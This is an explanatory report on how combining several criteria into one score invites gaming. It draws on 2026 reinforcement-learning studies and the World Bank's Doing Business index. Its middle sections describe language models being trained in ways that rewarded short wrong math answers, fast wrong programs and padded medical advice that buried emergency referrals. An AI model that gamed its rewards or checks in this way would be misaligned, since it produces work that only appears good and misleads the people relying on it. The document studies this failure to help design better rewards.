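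The theorem covers any continuous score that rises with each listed attribute, which includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of positive scores. The minimum doesn't rise with each attribute separately, but the argument still works because the system can spread what it takes over all the listed attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0, so the total falls to 14.1.

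Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. They suggest that the designer either stop the system from changing the omitted attributes or keep updating the score to include whatever matters most at the time. Updating works in their model if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. An evaluator could imitate this by rotating the checks in a composite score, but would still have to monitor the omitted ones to know when to bring them back.

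### Correct answers and short answers

Three studies from 2026 test aggregation rules in language model training. They mainly use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Developers often combine several criteria into the reward with a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this sum as the basic formula for checklist-based rewards.

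In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. The next table shows the rewards under three of their rules.

| Answer | Equal-weight average | Minimum | Gate on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
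| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A second experiment replaced brevity with a deliberately bad reward for any negative answer, although only about 5 percent of the problems have negative correct answers. The results below are the share of new problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | 4B model, brevity | 4B model, negative answers | 1.7B model, brevity | 1.7B model, negative answers |
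|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

With the equal-weight average and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens, which are little more than guesses. Guessing can score higher than working through a problem. If working gives the right answer 90 percent of the time but always takes more than 200 tokens, while a guess is always short and always wrong, working scores 0.45 on average and guessing scores 0.5. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with three possible actions, that training converges on the easier reward from any starting point if the rule treats the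 two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone.

The minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so that proof doesn't apply to it, but training on it still failed. Before training, only 0.3 percent of the 4B model's answers were both correct and short. The model could gain quickly by guessing, and its guesses ended up right about a fifth of the time. The gated model did better even when judged by the minimum, with 33 percent of its answers correct and short, compared with 21 percent for the model trained on the minimum. The minimum would therefore have ranked the two finished models correctly, but during training it gave no reward for the long correct answers that the gated model learned to shorten.

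This also counts against the geometric and harmonic means. When every reward is 0 or 1, both equal the minimum, so the training would have been the same. All three rules may still be good for judging finished systems, even if they are poor guides for improving them.

Giving brevity or negativity a weight of only 0.1 helped in one of the four cases. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread. If all of the model's answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in brevity or negativity, and the division cancels the 0.1 weight.

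The gate lowered the 4B model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, and made its answers 44 percent shorter. When the researchers trained the models to write programs, the models learned to write fast programs that were wrong if correctness and speed were weighted equally, while the gate preserved accuracy and reduced running time.

Li and colleagues chose the gate reward by training a model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changed the model's behaviour least. This method selected correctness every time. They acknowledge that a reward that changes behaviour little may still be a bad one. Their method also assumes that a single criterion deserves priority, so a developer with two essential criteria, such as faithfulness and relearning for a published model, would need another approach.

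### Moving weight to the rewards that lag

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and limited length. When the three rewards had equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 (out of 3) between steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to write short, correctly formatted but wrong answers.

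Their method, AMRP, multiplies three factors to get each reward's weight. The weight is higher if the reward has a lower recent average than the others, varies a lot, or has stopped improving. They compared AMRP with equal weights and with two earlier adaptive rules, one favouring low-scoring rewards and the other favouring rewards that are improving. The table gives results for a 4B Qwen model, averaged over three sets of problems, with the harmonic means recalculated from the component scores.

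| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 40.2 | 25.6 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| More weight on low rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 68.8 | 43.5 |
| More weight on improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 60.7 |

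AMRP was the only one of the four trained versions to improve on the untrained model's accuracy. But the overall score that Yuan and colleagues report, the arithmetic mean of the three components, ranks AMRP last. Anyone who chose a model by that score would pick one that had become worse at mathematics. The harmonic mean would lead to the same choice, and only the minimum ranks AMRP first. AMRP's lower scores for format and length are partly a side effect of its better reasoning, because it more often ran out of space before finishing hard problems.

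Adaptive weights did not always help. Favouring low rewards, which sounds similar to what AMRP does, left the model's accuracy 12 points lower than before training. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 37.5 percent under GRPO, 52.5 percent under a variant that normalises each reward separately, and 54.3 percent under PPO, an older algorithm. Much of the collapse therefore came from combining equal weights with GRPO, not from the weights alone.

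AMRP also gives a lagging reward more weight regardless of why it lags. The model may have neglected it, the check may be broken, or nobody may be able to score well on it. Yuan and colleagues state that their method does not validate the rewards. At any given step the reward is still a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for being wrong by being short. AMRP only reduces how much brevity can compensate when accuracy is lagging.

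### Medical advice scored with a checklist

Checklists create more opportunities for compensation because they contain many small items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model judged medical advice against a list of criteria and added up the weighted results as a reward. The researchers then scored the trained model on coverage, with criteria of the kind used in training, and on appropriateness, with physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

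With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in other text.

The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria. In the main alternative, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group counted toward the reward only if the answer met all its criteria.

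| Reward for the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One group containing everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |
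| One overall judgement of the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The wording of the criteria, the training method and the data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that aggregation contributed to the problem. Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since partial credit and a single overall judgement did about as well as groups in which every criterion had to be met. All three versions stop rewarding each small criterion separately.

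None of the trained versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the reward still adding the groups' results together. But the version with only one group has no separate results to add, and it scored no better. A missing criterion seems a more likely explanation, because few checklist items penalise an answer for burying good advice in unnecessary material.

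The researchers also tested the rewards before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point. Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from mentioning an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. A developer could run this test on any composite score before using it, and here it would have revealed both the original problem and the limits of grouping the criteria.

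The damage also depended on the subject. In a comparison using 200 prompts per subject, training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. On a benchmark of research questions, where broad coverage is part of the goal, the weighted sum did slightly better than the rewritten groups. The appropriateness scores come from a language model applying the physicians' criteria, so they are weaker evidence than doctors' judgements would be. However, in two other comparisons, model judges saw the medical answers without any criteria and preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent of cases.

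### The World Bank's Doing Business index

From 2004 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a report that ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations were for small and medium-sized companies. For the final edition, the Bank scaled 41 components from 0 to 100, averaged them into ten indicators, and averaged those into a total, using equal weights at both steps. A panel of outside economists reviewed the project in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). The panel found that the Bank had cited the report in support of $15.5 billion in lending, and that countries paid close attention to their rank.

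Some governments responded with useful reforms. Others reportedly made minor technical changes that improved their rank. The tax indicator had four equally weighted parts, each worth one fortieth of the total, so a 40-point improvement in one part raised the total by one point. One point could still move a country up several places because many countries had similar totals. The index mostly measured what the law required of an imaginary company, so a change in the law could raise a country's score even if real companies noticed no difference.

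The index also left out much of what regulation is for. Its early form gave higher scores for low taxes and weak job protection without counting the benefits of public services or secure work. The Bank later stopped giving extra credit for tax rates below 26.1 percent and removed the labour indicator from the ranking. These changes reduced the reward for cutting taxes and protections, but the index still did not measure the benefits it had left out.

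Pressure to change the data was a separate problem. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. According to Alfaro and colleagues, an earlier audit found that staff had altered scores to make Saudi Arabia the top reformer and to push Azerbaijan out of the top ten. The audit also found that managers had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data, according to the news report *External review finds deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings*.

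In these cases people changed the inputs even though the country's regulations had not changed. A geometric mean or a minimum would not have prevented this, and neither would publishing the component scores, which the Bank already did. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing the anonymised answers of each lawyer or other expert who supplied data, recruiting more of these experts and choosing them more impartially. For some indicators, more than a sixth of countries had only one or two respondents. Bloomberg (2021) reports that the panel also wanted the Bank to stop selling advice to countries on how to improve their rank.

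The total still played a part, because staff altered scores to change the ranking. Alfaro and colleagues recommended that the Bank abolish the total and the ranking but keep collecting the data. Managers had rejected similar advice in 2013, partly because competition for rank gave the report its influence and partly because someone else would calculate a ranking anyway. The panel replied that the Bank and its clients would probably give an outsider's ranking less weight.

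On 16 September 2021, four days before the panel's report became public, the Bank ended *Doing Business*. World Bank (2021) cites the data irregularities, the ethical questions they raised and the need for trust in its research as background to the decision, so the closure does not prove that equal weighting had failed. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* recognises that rankings strongly motivate governments but advises the Bank not to use such indicators as explicit goals for reform.

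### Conditions that raise the risk

Letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another does the most damage when one criterion is harder to improve. In the effort example, if both criteria had taken the same effort to improve, every split would have given the same arithmetic mean, and the developer would have had no reason to neglect either one. If the rule doesn't allow this compensation, a difference in difficulty lowers the total but gives the developer no reason to abandon the harder criterion.

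The risk also grows when the criteria are weakly or negatively correlated and selection is strong. Suppose a developer produces many versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest sum of two normally distributed scores. The second score varies three times as much as the first. The table shows how many standard deviations the chosen version's first score is above or below average.

| Correlation between the criteria | Best of 10 versions | Best of 1,000 versions |
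|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.07 | +2.25 |
| 0 | +0.49 | +1.02 |
| -0.5 | -0.29 | -0.61 |

Strong selection on the total improves both criteria when they are positively correlated, but at a correlation of -0.5 it lowers the first score, and searching through more versions lowers it further. The results from AMRP fit this pattern. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on three highly correlated criteria (helpfulness, correctness and coherence), AMRP improved on equal weights by only about half a point out of 100.

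Developers can reduce the pressure by optimising less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason. In the medical experiment, however, a penalty for moving away from the original model preserved appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Failures are harder to notice when a score's components aren't published. In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, someone who saw only the total reward would have thought training was going well while accuracy fell by two thirds. But publishing the components has a disadvantage, because it shows developers or governments which ones are easiest to improve.

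An evaluator can publish every component and still leave one good check out of the total score, as the medical researchers did with the physicians' criteria. That check stays useful only while nobody selects systems by it. If a developer starts choosing between training runs by their appropriateness scores, appropriateness becomes part of the target, and the evaluator needs a new check.
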